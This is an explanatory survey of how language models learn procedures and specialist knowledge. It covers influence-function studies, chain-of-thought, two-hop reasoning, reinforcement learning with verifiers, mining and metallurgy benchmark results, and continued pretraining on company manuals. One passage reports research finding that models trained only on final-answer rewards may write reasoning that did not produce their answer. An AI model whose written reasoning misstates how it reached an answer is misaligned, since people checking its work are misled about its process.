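H, the Hessian, describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. Where the gradient changes fast, a small shift in a parameter cancels a document's contribution to it, so the document has less effect. If the rates for the invented model's two parameters are 2 and 0.5, the recovery document's score becomes 0.45/2 + 0.02/0.5 = 0.265. A score of 1 means that the document raises the log probability of the answer by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. For a real model, H has too many entries to compute, so researchers approximate it.

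Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each from the pretraining text and scored every document against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The factual questions covered facts such as the world's tallest mountain, and each model got half of them wrong. The reasoning questions covered sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers chose these types because the models got at least 80 per cent of them right when they wrote out their steps.

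### Methods for reasoning, statements for facts

Documents that helped with one reasoning question usually helped with others of the same type. For two slope questions with different points, for example, the 5 million scores tended to rise and fall together, as they should if the same documents teach a method that works for both. Ruis and colleagues found no such correlation for most pairs of factual questions. They also tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. These mostly showed no correlation either. However, some of the correlation among the reasoning questions seemed to come from how the steps were laid out.

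For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for the answer. They found it for 55 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure. For the reasoning questions, they found a full answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the answer to at least one step appeared in sampled documents that scored too low to reach the top 500.

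High-scoring documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. One was a short JavaScript function that took two points and returned the equation of the line through them. Documents like this appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. By contrast, a trivia page that gave the height of Everest was in the top ten for only four of the 40 factual questions, and it also contained the answer to one of the others.

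Individual documents also influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. This suggests that a model learns a method from many documents, each contributing a little. If that also holds for the two-product formula, a model could learn it from scattered worked examples, even if no single example appeared often.

Computer code was unusually influential for reasoning. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites with a lot of programming content, were 50 to 62 times as common among the top 50 documents as in the sample overall. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely, and among those that influenced answers to the control questions. Code clearly affects the reasoning answers, but it's uncertain which code helps or why.

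### How far to trust influence scores

Ruis and colleagues checked their method by retraining only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading questions, removed the 2,000 with the highest influence and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 38 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when they removed 2,000 questions at random, so the influence scores identify examples that matter in fine-tuning. They didn't have the resources to run the same test for pretraining.

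Another weakness is that the models might have memorised answers from rare documents outside the sample of 5 million, which the search would miss. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the high-scoring documents were so relevant and many answers to individual steps were in the sample but scored low. Their calculation also ignored the attention layers and the effect of fine-tuning.

Later work casts more doubt on the factual half of the comparison. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that link two names, such as Paris and France. They checked whether influence scores identified those sentences as the source of facts that only the model trained on them had learned. At best, 35 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names. With one common approximation on Wikipedia text, 66 per cent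 mentioned only one of them. The scores did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86 per cent.

Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that examples with high influence scores are usually relevant but often lack the specific property under study. They point out that Ruis and colleagues never tested for this with controlled training data. Their own models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so large models might behave differently. An earlier study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. However, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, used influence scores to choose worked examples for fine-tuning and got better results in mathematics than with other selection methods.

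Evidence that doesn't depend on influence scores also suggests that models learn methods. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), small models trained on abstract sequences generated by simple procedures before training on other tasks. This helped them learn skills such as finding one item in a long list. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sequences, which kept the same tokens but destroyed their order.

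It seems reasonable that models can learn a method from documents that use other numbers. It is less certain that they don't also retrieve memorised answers, because an imperfect score can miss a document that influenced the answer. The tasks were also among the most common in mathematics. Far fewer pages explain the two-product formula than explain slopes, and none of these studies shows how many worked examples a model needs to learn a rarer method.

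### Writing out the steps

A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. If it must give the recovery immediately, it has to do two subtractions, two multiplications and a division within that amount. If it writes the steps first, it can spread the work over many tokens. Once it has written "f − t = 0.72", it can use the 0.72 from its context in the next step. People call this written-out reasoning a chain of thought.

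The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how step-by-step reasoning in language models developed. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that large models did better on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks when prompted to write intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues then had a model solve each problem several times and took the most common answer. In another method, STaR, a model wrote explanations and was then fine-tuned on those that led to correct answers.

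Errors still build up from step to step. A model that gets each step of a four-step calculation right 95 per cent of the time gets the whole calculation right about 81 per cent of the time, unless it corrects a mistake.

The steps a model writes may also not be the ones that produced its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined models trained with rewards only for the final answer. The researchers measured whether the reasoning affected the answer and whether a separate checker could reach the same answer from that reasoning. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A plant metallurgist who reads a model's working should therefore check the numbers, even if the explanation looks right.

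### Joining facts learned apart

Many procedures require a model to combine facts from different documents. Suppose a survey report on an invented deposit, Elk Ridge, states that its copper is in chalcopyrite, and a textbook states that xanthate is the usual collector for chalcopyrite. Anyone who has read both can work out which collector to try on Elk Ridge ore. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes one step from the deposit to the mineral and another from the mineral to the collector.

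Models often fail such questions even when they can answer both single questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies that looked inside models for the cause. Often the model had retrieved the linking item, here chalcopyrite, but its later layers did not use it. This is likely because a model processes each token through its layers in a fixed order. If the model retrieves chalcopyrite only in a late layer, the parameters that link it to xanthate may be in a layer the calculation has already passed. Writing "chalcopyrite" avoids this problem because the word then passes through every layer from the start.

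In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this kind of joining on artificial facts, without written steps. A standard model answered almost no two-hop questions if the linking item had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then built models that pass the linking item to a second round of processing as a token. Two of the three versions answered almost every question when training scored only the answer. With ordinary training on every token, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

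Models also struggle to combine two facts when both are in front of them, so memory isn't the only difficulty. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to guess at random when the context also contains distracting statements. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), from the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's study of storage capacity, describes a test of 8-billion-parameter models pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. The test gave the birth years of three people, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those others was born. The best models were right about half the time, compared with 33 per cent from guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

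Despite these results, large models can answer some two-hop questions without written steps, according to *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025). *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes training models to carry intermediate results internally, a method that performed nearly as well as written-out reasoning on two-hop questions.

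Training examples that show facts in use also help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, built an artificial world of 64 objects and 8 relations, or 512 single facts. They trained a small model on every fact individually, but included only some of the facts in worked chains of several steps. They then tested it on chains that used at least one fact that had not appeared in a training chain. A mixture of single facts and worked chains gave better results than either alone, and longer chains generally needed a larger share of single facts.

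Huang and colleagues had their model write out every intermediate result, while Zhang and Chen required the answer immediately. This probably explains much of the difference between their results. If a model has seen worked examples and writes out its steps, it could therefore use a fact about Elk Ridge that appeared in none of those examples. But real deposits are much messier than 64 objects, and the model must also have learned the fact, possibly from a single report.

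### Practice on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a procedure that a model already carries out some of the time. For each problem, the model writes several attempts, often 8 or 16, and a program called a verifier checks the final answers. In a common version, training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the average, so training makes their tokens more likely. The wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so training makes their tokens less likely.

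The verifier doesn't need to check the steps. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-R1 received separate rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, but none for its reasoning. It still began to check its own work during training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such behaviours as arising from training "rather than being pre-programmed".

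People still supply the verifier. For recovery questions, it could be a one-line program that marks answers using the two-product formula. A programmer would have coded the method, but only for marking, and the model would never be given the formula. Verifiers also exist for computer programs, which can be run against tests, and for formal proofs. Few questions in a metallurgical handbook have answers that a program can check so easily.

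The method also needs some early success. If all eight attempts are wrong, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is especially common when a model has had no exposure to a field or a style of reasoning. A model that had never read about mass balances would probably not arrive at the two-product formula by chance.

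### New ability, or better use of the old one

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using what it learned in pretraining. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92 per cent. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can reach the answer, even if it rarely does.

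In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the trained models often did better than the originals when given few attempts but worse when given many. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the training did not extend what the models could solve.

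Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence for this view in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They studied a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its single-attempt success rate (pass@1) from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. This changed only about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the original model start with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the gain.

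So the original model could already write most of a successful solution. But the few replaced tokens changed everything after them, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. Choosing the next step is a large part of following a procedure, and the original model did this badly.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the decline in pass@k is misleading. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it does make the model's solutions less varied. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through the data. On two hard tests, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

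During the same training, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. In their set-up, a wrong answer scores −1 and isn't compared with an average, so a model can learn to avoid failed approaches before it succeeds.

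*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar gain in a model that reads images. On mazes that needed at least five steps and two turns, the original model failed all 512 attempts. After training, it could handle paths of about six steps, up from two, and solved about 10 per cent of two-turn mazes.

Even 512 failures can't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent could produce them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small steps the model can already do, which makes long chains of them possible. This might reconcile the two views. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never succeed in 256 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the chain 12 per cent of the time.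 The model could already do each step, but for practical purposes its ability to finish the chain is new.

That account fits both sets of results better than either extreme. It also implies a limit, because a model has to learn the small steps from some source, and for specialist methods that source is mostly text. The evidence comes from fairly small models working on mathematics and mazes, so it may not carry over directly to metallurgical procedures or to the largest models.

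### What the text leaves out

Textbooks and papers tend to describe what worked. A paper on a difficult ore might report the flotation reagent that raised recovery to 90 per cent and leave out the nine that failed, or mention them in one sentence. A model trained on such texts gets little information about which plausible methods fail.

The same habit affects how people write solutions. A textbook solution leaves out the wrong turn the author took first. In the AIME experiment, the original model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per solution and the trained one about 5.7 times, which may partly reflect how rarely published solutions show someone changing course. But Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit by inserting such words according to fixed rules, because the model has to detect when something has gone wrong.

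Authors also omit steps that their readers would take for granted. The two-product formula assumes that the three samples represent the same ore over the same period and that the plant is running steadily. A page that gives only the formula and an example leaves out these assumptions. Small assay errors also matter. If the laboratory reports tailings of 0.09 per cent instead of 0.08, the calculated recovery falls from 90.3 to 89.1 per cent, even though the process has not changed.

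The order in which people check the possible causes of a fault is perhaps the hardest part to learn from text. If the tailings grade rises to 0.14 per cent, the formula now gives a recovery of 83.0 per cent, but it doesn't show why recovery changed. The mill may be grinding too coarsely, the lime pump may have failed, the ore may have partly oxidised, or someone may have mixed up two samples. A handbook can list all of these causes, but usually by subject rather than in the order to check them. An experienced metallurgist would probably have the sample retested and read the pH meter before ordering a study of the minerals, because those checks are quick and cheap and often identify the cause.

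A good troubleshooting guide may give an order for checking possible causes, but the right order depends on the plant and on what has failed there recently. Shift logs record some of this, but they seldom appear in public training text. An entry such as "recovery low, adjusted lime, OK by morning" also doesn't show what the operator ruled out first or whether the lime fixed the problem, since the ore may have changed overnight.

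## What models know about mining and metallurgy when tested

Researchers usually measure a model's specialist knowledge by giving it questions from a course or textbook and scoring its answers against a key. The tests closest to copper mining and refining cover an introductory mining course, rare-earth metals and metallurgical engineering.

### An introductory mining course

*Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models on Course-Embedded Mining Engineering Multiple-Choice Questions* (Arranz, 2026) uses 100 questions from the quizzes and exams of a course at the University of the Philippines Diliman. The course's instructors wrote the questions and never posted them online, so the answer key is unlikely to be in a model's training data. The questions cover prospecting, ore geology, mine development, surface and underground mining, mining law, and land restoration after mining. No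 section covers mineral processing or refining, so the questions test knowledge of copper production only up to the crusher.

Eight models took the exam three times each, with a prompt that asked only for the letter of each answer. Arranz compared their average scores with those of 100 students who took the course between 2022 and 2024. The students scored between 29 and 95, with a mean of 68.5.

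| Model | Release | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | March 2025 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | September 2025 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.3 |

GPT-5 scored at the 84th percentile of the students and Gemini 1.0 scored at the 5th. Google's models went from near the bottom of the class to near the top in about 15 months.

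Small differences in the table mean little, because a score of 79 on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Arranz compared the models in pairs with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The published result for GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 implies that GPT-5 alone got 19 questions right and Gemini 1.5 alone got 7 right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The difference between any two of the four highest-scoring models could be due to chance.

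Arranz also sorted the questions into those that needed recall or understanding and those that needed calculation or analysis. Arranz found no link between question type and accuracy for seven of the eight models. GPT-4 was the exception, but with eight tests there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one will look statistically significant by luck. Arranz still warns that the models have significant limitations on complex problems that depend on context.

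That doesn't prove the models handled both types equally well. If half the questions were of each type, a model averaging 79 per cent would need a gap of about 16 points between the two for the difference to be statistically significant. The warning may still be correct, but this exam gives it little support, because it had only 100 questions and no long problems.

### Rare earths

*CREA-Eval* (Na, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from Chinese platforms on 2,443 questions about rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes the neodymium in strong magnets. Of these questions, 360 were on pyrometallurgy, the extraction and refining of metals at high temperature, as in a copper smelter. The rest covered magnets, light-emitting materials, hydrogen storage and chemical analysis.

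The best model, a version of ByteDance's Doubao, got 76.4 per cent right overall. Every model did better on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions than on questions where it had to supply the answer. The best score on fill-in-the-blank questions was 59.8 per cent. Na and colleagues concluded that even the best model would struggle with real production tasks.

Most models did relatively well on the pyrometallurgy questions that had fixed answers, but much worse on the short-answer ones. Na and colleagues suggest that the models learned individual facts from texts about other subjects but saw too few texts that connected those facts within pyrometallurgy. They did not test this explanation, though it would fit with the trouble models have combining facts they learned separately. Strict marking may also have contributed to the gap, since a short answer counted as correct only if it contained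 everything in the reference answer and contradicted none of it.

The models also gave a confidence level with their answers. When a well-calibrated model reports 80 per cent confidence, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. All 22 models were overconfident, although nearly all were right more often when they reported more confidence. An engineer could therefore use the reported confidence to decide which answers to check first, but high confidence would not justify leaving an answer unchecked.

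The way Na and colleagues made the questions weakens the results. They collected texts from the internet and had a language model turn sentences from them into questions. For true-or-false questions, it either copied a sentence word for word or negated it. A model pretrained on the original sentence might recognise it without understanding it. For fill-in-the-blank questions, it removed part of a sentence, and some blanks may have had several reasonable answers. People then checked the questions, and a second check of 100 questions found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent.

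The language model Qwen3-Max marked the written answers. It was also one of the 22 models tested and came sixth, so any bias towards its own answers did not put it first.

### Why choosing an answer is easier than producing one

Part of the difference is guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k)/4

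and therefore k = (score − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 70 per cent corresponds to knowing 60 per cent of the answers.

*Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (Bajan and Lambard, 2025) provides data for a rough check of this formula. The study tested 15 models on 644 materials science and metallurgical engineering questions from GATE, an Indian entrance exam for postgraduate engineering courses. The questions included 67 calculations with four answer options and 224 with none. The table applies the correction for guessing to five of the models.

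| Model | Calculations with options | Corrected for guessing | Calculations without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 67% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 39% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 31% | 8% | 5% |

Guessing seems to account for most of the gap. The comparison is approximate, because the two groups contain different questions and 67 questions is a small sample. Still, Llama 2 70B did much worse without answer options, getting about one in twenty calculations right, compared with almost a third when it had them.

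Options also help a model that has partial knowledge. Suppose a model has to name the usual collector for copper sulphides, and gives "lime" a probability of 0.30, "xanthate" 0.10 and "cyanide" 0.04. Without options, its most likely answer is lime, which is wrong. If the options are xanthate, cyanide and two chemicals with lower probabilities, the model will probably choose xanthate, which is correct. Including lime, as a good examiner would, makes the question harder, so the difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on its wrong options.

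The options can even rescue a calculation that has gone completely wrong. One GATE question asks for the voltage needed to refine impure copper with an activity of 0.9 at 300 K. Activity is a measure of effective concentration, and pure copper has an activity of 1. The correct calculation is

V = (RT/2F) × ln(1/0.9) = 0.0129 × 0.105 = 0.00136 volts

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and F is Faraday's constant, the charge on a mole of electrons. The 2 is there because each copper ion carries two charges. Leaving it out gives 2.72 millivolts, which is one of the wrong options.

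Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, used a meaningless formula and got 3,670 volts. It then chose the correct option, 1.36 millivolts. Bajan and Lambard grade multiple-choice questions only on the letter chosen, so this answer counts as correct. Without the options, the model's answer would have been about 2.7 million times too large.

### A metallurgy exam

Across all 644 GATE questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.9 per cent and GPT-4o 83.8 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent from guessing. The best open model, Llama 3 70B, scored 56.0 per cent. Both leading models correctly answered more than 70 per cent of the calculation questions that had no answer options. This is better evidence of skill than the overall score, because guessing rarely gets such questions right. All 15 models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

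Past GATE papers are public, so the models' training data may include some of the questions and their answers. Many of the questions are about the structure and strength of finished materials, so a high overall score doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge of how to get metal out of ore.

Bajan and Lambard had GPT-4o mark the answers, including its own, and checked samples by hand. With a simple instruction, GPT-4o rejected so many of Llama 2 7B's correct answers that the model scored 85 instead of 133. A more detailed instruction raised GPT-4o's agreement with human marking to 97.9 per cent. The remaining errors are too few to affect a comparison between 84 and 56 per cent, but an unchecked marker can greatly distort a weak model's score.

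### Melting points

Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025), in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, tested small open models on a simple set of metallurgical facts, the melting points of the chemical elements. These were base models, pretrained but not fine-tuned to answer questions, and they had no access to a search engine or database. The prompt first gave the value of pi and the melting point of ice to show the required format.

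Among models with about 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters, the larger ones reproduced more values correctly. Melting points appear in many tables, so this fits the earlier finding that models recall common facts best. For the same reason, the test provides little evidence of how well models recall rarer numbers, such as the melting range of one smelter's slag.

All three models also gave melting points for helium, which doesn't freeze at normal pressure, and for elements that decay too quickly for anyone to have measured theirs. The prompt may have encouraged this, since both of its example answers were numbers. Ehrenhofer and colleagues point out that false values can become less common if the prompt includes an instruction for what to write when no value exists. But a metallurgist asking about an unfamiliar alloy may not know whether a reliable value exists, and so may not think to include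 that instruction.

### Newer models and petroleum engineering

The mining, rare-earth and GATE tests all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably score higher on Arranz's questions, given the improvement from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.5. But results from petroleum engineering suggest that new models can still do badly on detailed industrial knowledge. Like mining, petroleum engineering combines geology, heavy equipment and conditions that differ from site to site.

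*PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,200 questions about drilling, oil production and reservoirs, the underground rock that holds the oil. The test had equal numbers of multiple-choice, true-or-false, definition and short-answer questions. Kimi K2.5 had the best multiple-choice score, 65.3 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro had the best true-or-false score, 74.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 got 54.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right.

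Most models did worst on the multiple-choice questions about drilling. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the subject's dependence on specific tool parameters, operating rules and industry standards, which are rare in general text. This explanation is plausible given what other studies found about rare facts, and mining also has many such details. But they did not count how often these facts appear in training text.

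Some of the scores look odd. Grok 4.2 got only 11 of the 100 multiple-choice drilling questions right. If each question had four options, random guessing would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries, so ignorance alone can't explain the result. Wang and colleagues attribute it to excessive reasoning about the wrong options, but a problem with the answer format or the answer key could have the same effect. GPT-5.4's scores in the three subjects add up to 141 out of 300, but the paper gives its total as 125, so its accuracy was either 47 or 42 per cent.

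Unlike in the rare-earth test, the models scored higher when they wrote their own answers. Most averaged between 7 and 8.4 out of 10 on definitions and short answers. The higher scores probably reflect the marking more than the models' knowledge. Two language models marked the answers, and accuracy counted for only 40 per cent of a short answer's score and 25 per cent of a definition's. Most of the remaining marks for short answers were for being concise, logical and relevant. Under the published weights, a short answer with half marks for accuracy and full marks for those qualities would score 7.5.

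The same markers gave the human-written reference answers only 6.5 for short answers and 6.8 for definitions. Wang and colleagues say this is because the markers also looked at the models' reasoning, while the reference answers contained only conclusions. Since most of the models scored higher than the reference answers, an engineer can't use these scores to judge how often the models are correct.

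### What an exam score can establish

The results are strong evidence that a machine can know about mining without a programmer writing the facts into it as rules. GPT-5, a general model, scored above most students on unpublished questions about prospecting and mine design. By contrast, SRI's researchers had to interview geologists about each type of deposit before PROSPECTOR could assess it. Specialists may have written some of GPT-5's fine-tuning examples on mining, but the model would still have had to learn from those examples how to answer questions worded differently.

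In one respect, the scores probably understate what the models can do. Arranz asked them only for the letter of the answer and gave them no textbook to consult, whereas working engineers look things up routinely. Arranz notes that other prompts might produce better results, especially on multi-step problems.

In other respects, an exam score is weaker evidence about a model than about a student. A student who scores 79 has usually also attended lectures, handled rocks and perhaps visited a mine, so teachers can reasonably expect some abilities that the exam didn't test. A model may have the exam knowledge without those abilities. Its score is a fair measure of how well it answers similar questions, but using the score to predict how well it would plan a blast requires separate evidence that the two are correlated in models.

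Exams also count every question equally. A model loses as many marks for getting the date of a mining law wrong as for choosing the wrong support for a tunnel roof, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how dangerous their mistakes would be.

Broader engineering tests share some of these limits. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) presents 57,750 questions with answers in nine fields, including chemical and materials engineering but not mining. Some ask for a design or the cause of a fault, which is closer to an engineer's work than answering multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 and two other leading models averaged more than 4.3 out of 5. But the researchers say the benchmark doesn't cover legal responsibility for a design or compliance with local regulations, because it can't supply the context and liability these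 involve.

An exam question also has to include the data needed to answer it, and finding those data is much of the work in a real mine or plant. The GATE question about copper gives the activity and the temperature, and the correct answer is 1.36 millivolts. A real refinery tank needs roughly a quarter of a volt, nearly 200 times as much, mainly to drive the current through the solution. An engineer setting that voltage needs to know the spacing of the plates, the composition of the solution and the intended current.

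An exam question might give the slope of a pit wall and require a calculation of how much waste rock the mine must remove, but engineers at a real pit have to choose the slope. For a straight wall 300 metres high, reducing the slope from 45 to 40 degrees adds about 8,600 cubic metres of rock per metre of wall length, or about 23 million tonnes per kilometre if the rock weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. The steeper wall saves the cost of moving this rock, but it may collapse, and the engineers can judge that risk only from drill core, rock strength tests and groundwater measurements at the site.

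## How specialist knowledge is added after general training

Engineers choose a pit slope using rock strength tests and groundwater measurements, which are usually in the mining company's own files, along with its plant manuals and metallurgical reports. If the company never published these documents, no public model has learned from them in pretraining.

A company can give a trained model the contents of documents in four ways. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in the documents, and fine-tuning trains it on questions and answers based on them. Both change the model's parameters. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and places them in the model's context, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The company can also put whole documents in the context without a search.

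Nornickel, a Russian producer of nickel, copper and palladium, used both kinds of training for its model MetalGPT-1. According to www1.ru (2025), the training text came to 10 gigabytes and included more than a million non-public documents, such as plant instructions, design documents and research reports. That averages at most two or three pages per document. The developers also prepared about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs and other examples. Their model card, nn-tech's *MetalGPT-1-AWQ*, lists the general model Qwen3-32B as the starting point but gives no test scores. In CIPR's *PJSC MMC Norilsk Nickel*, the company claims superior performance for design software that runs on the model, but outsiders can't check that claim without such scores.

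Suppose a smaller copper company has 2,000 manuals and reports of about 5,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all.

### Continued pretraining

For continued pretraining, the company needs only the text. If a manual gives the pH on flotation line 2 as 10.8, each pass through the manual should make the model a little more likely to predict "10.8" at that point.

Changing every parameter of a large model is expensive, because the training program has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction. Where the model used a table of parameters W, it now uses

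W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million parameters. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 parameters, or 0.8 per cent as many. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the usual reduction in trained parameters as a factor of 100 to 1,000, with a small loss in quality.

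Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, used LoRA to test how well continued pretraining teaches new facts. They chose 100 people and places and collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about them from the pretraining text of the open model OLMo. They replaced each page with its latest version, which contained new facts in a familiar style. After each pass through the pages, they asked the model ten questions about each person or place and measured how many of the correct answer's words it produced. They also tested its general skills with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and social situations.

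The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo with ordinary LoRA training.

| Passes | Loss | Factual recall | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 41% | 64% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 2.09 | 41% | 56% |
| 6 | 2.07 | 39% | 56% |
| 8 | 2.05 | 38% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 35% | 56% |

The loss kept falling, but the model recalled less after ten passes than it had before training. A variant that penalised large changes between passes reached 49 per cent after two passes and then fell to 42. Two other models behaved differently under ordinary LoRA training. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, stayed at about 51 per cent. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion, rose from 30 to 40 per cent within four passes and was still there after ten.

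Recall fell most sharply when the researchers trained this 1-billion-parameter model for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages. It peaked at 37 to 38 per cent after three to five passes, then fell to between 20 and 23 per cent. Repeating the same few pages probably caused the fall. The amount of training doesn't explain it, because 100 passes over 100 pages covers roughly as much text as one pass over all 9,171. A company training a model on a small set of manuals would be in a similar position.

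In Mousavi and colleagues' study, the 1-billion-parameter model's recall improved nearly as much for rarely mentioned people and places as for frequently mentioned ones. Over ten passes, it rose from 22 to 31 per cent for rare names and from 38 to 48 per cent for frequent ones. These averages don't support the paper's strong conclusion that the models hardly learned anything about the rare names. That conclusion comes from counting a name as learned only when recall reached 60 per cent, and the rare names started further below that threshold. Even the rare names, which included Michelle Obama and Ed Sheeran, each appeared in at least 1,000 documents. An ore deposit that appears in a single company report would be much harder to learn about.

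The loss of general skills was larger in the Llama models. Over ten passes, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 72 to 44 per cent and the smaller one from 50 to 26. Some of this drop may have occurred because the models failed to follow instructions. The smaller model got only 27 per cent on social questions with three options, which is worse than guessing, so it had probably stopped replying with a single letter as the prompt required. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions preserved most of the general skills but also prevented most of the learning.

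### Why a falling loss is poor evidence of learning

The loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens in a report state new facts. Suppose a report has 1,000 tokens, ten of which state facts such as the pH on line 2. Training lowers the loss on the other 990 tokens from 2.00 to 1.90, because the model learns the company's headings, units and phrases. The loss on the ten fact tokens rises from 3.0 to 5.0, so the model gives the right values about a seventh of the probability it gave them before. The average loss still falls, from 2.01 to 1.93. OLMo's loss fell by the same amount between the second and tenth passes.

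Even a low loss on the fact tokens shows only that the model can continue the manual's own sentences. Operators will word their questions differently, and the pretraining experiments showed that a model may not be able to answer if it has seen a fact in only one wording.

Mousavi and colleagues therefore recommend using factual tests rather than the loss to decide when to stop training. The copper company could write a few hundred questions before training, test the model on them after every pass and keep the version that scores highest. Because the highest of ten scores is partly luck, the company would need a separate set of questions to measure that version's accuracy.

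### Rewriting the documents first

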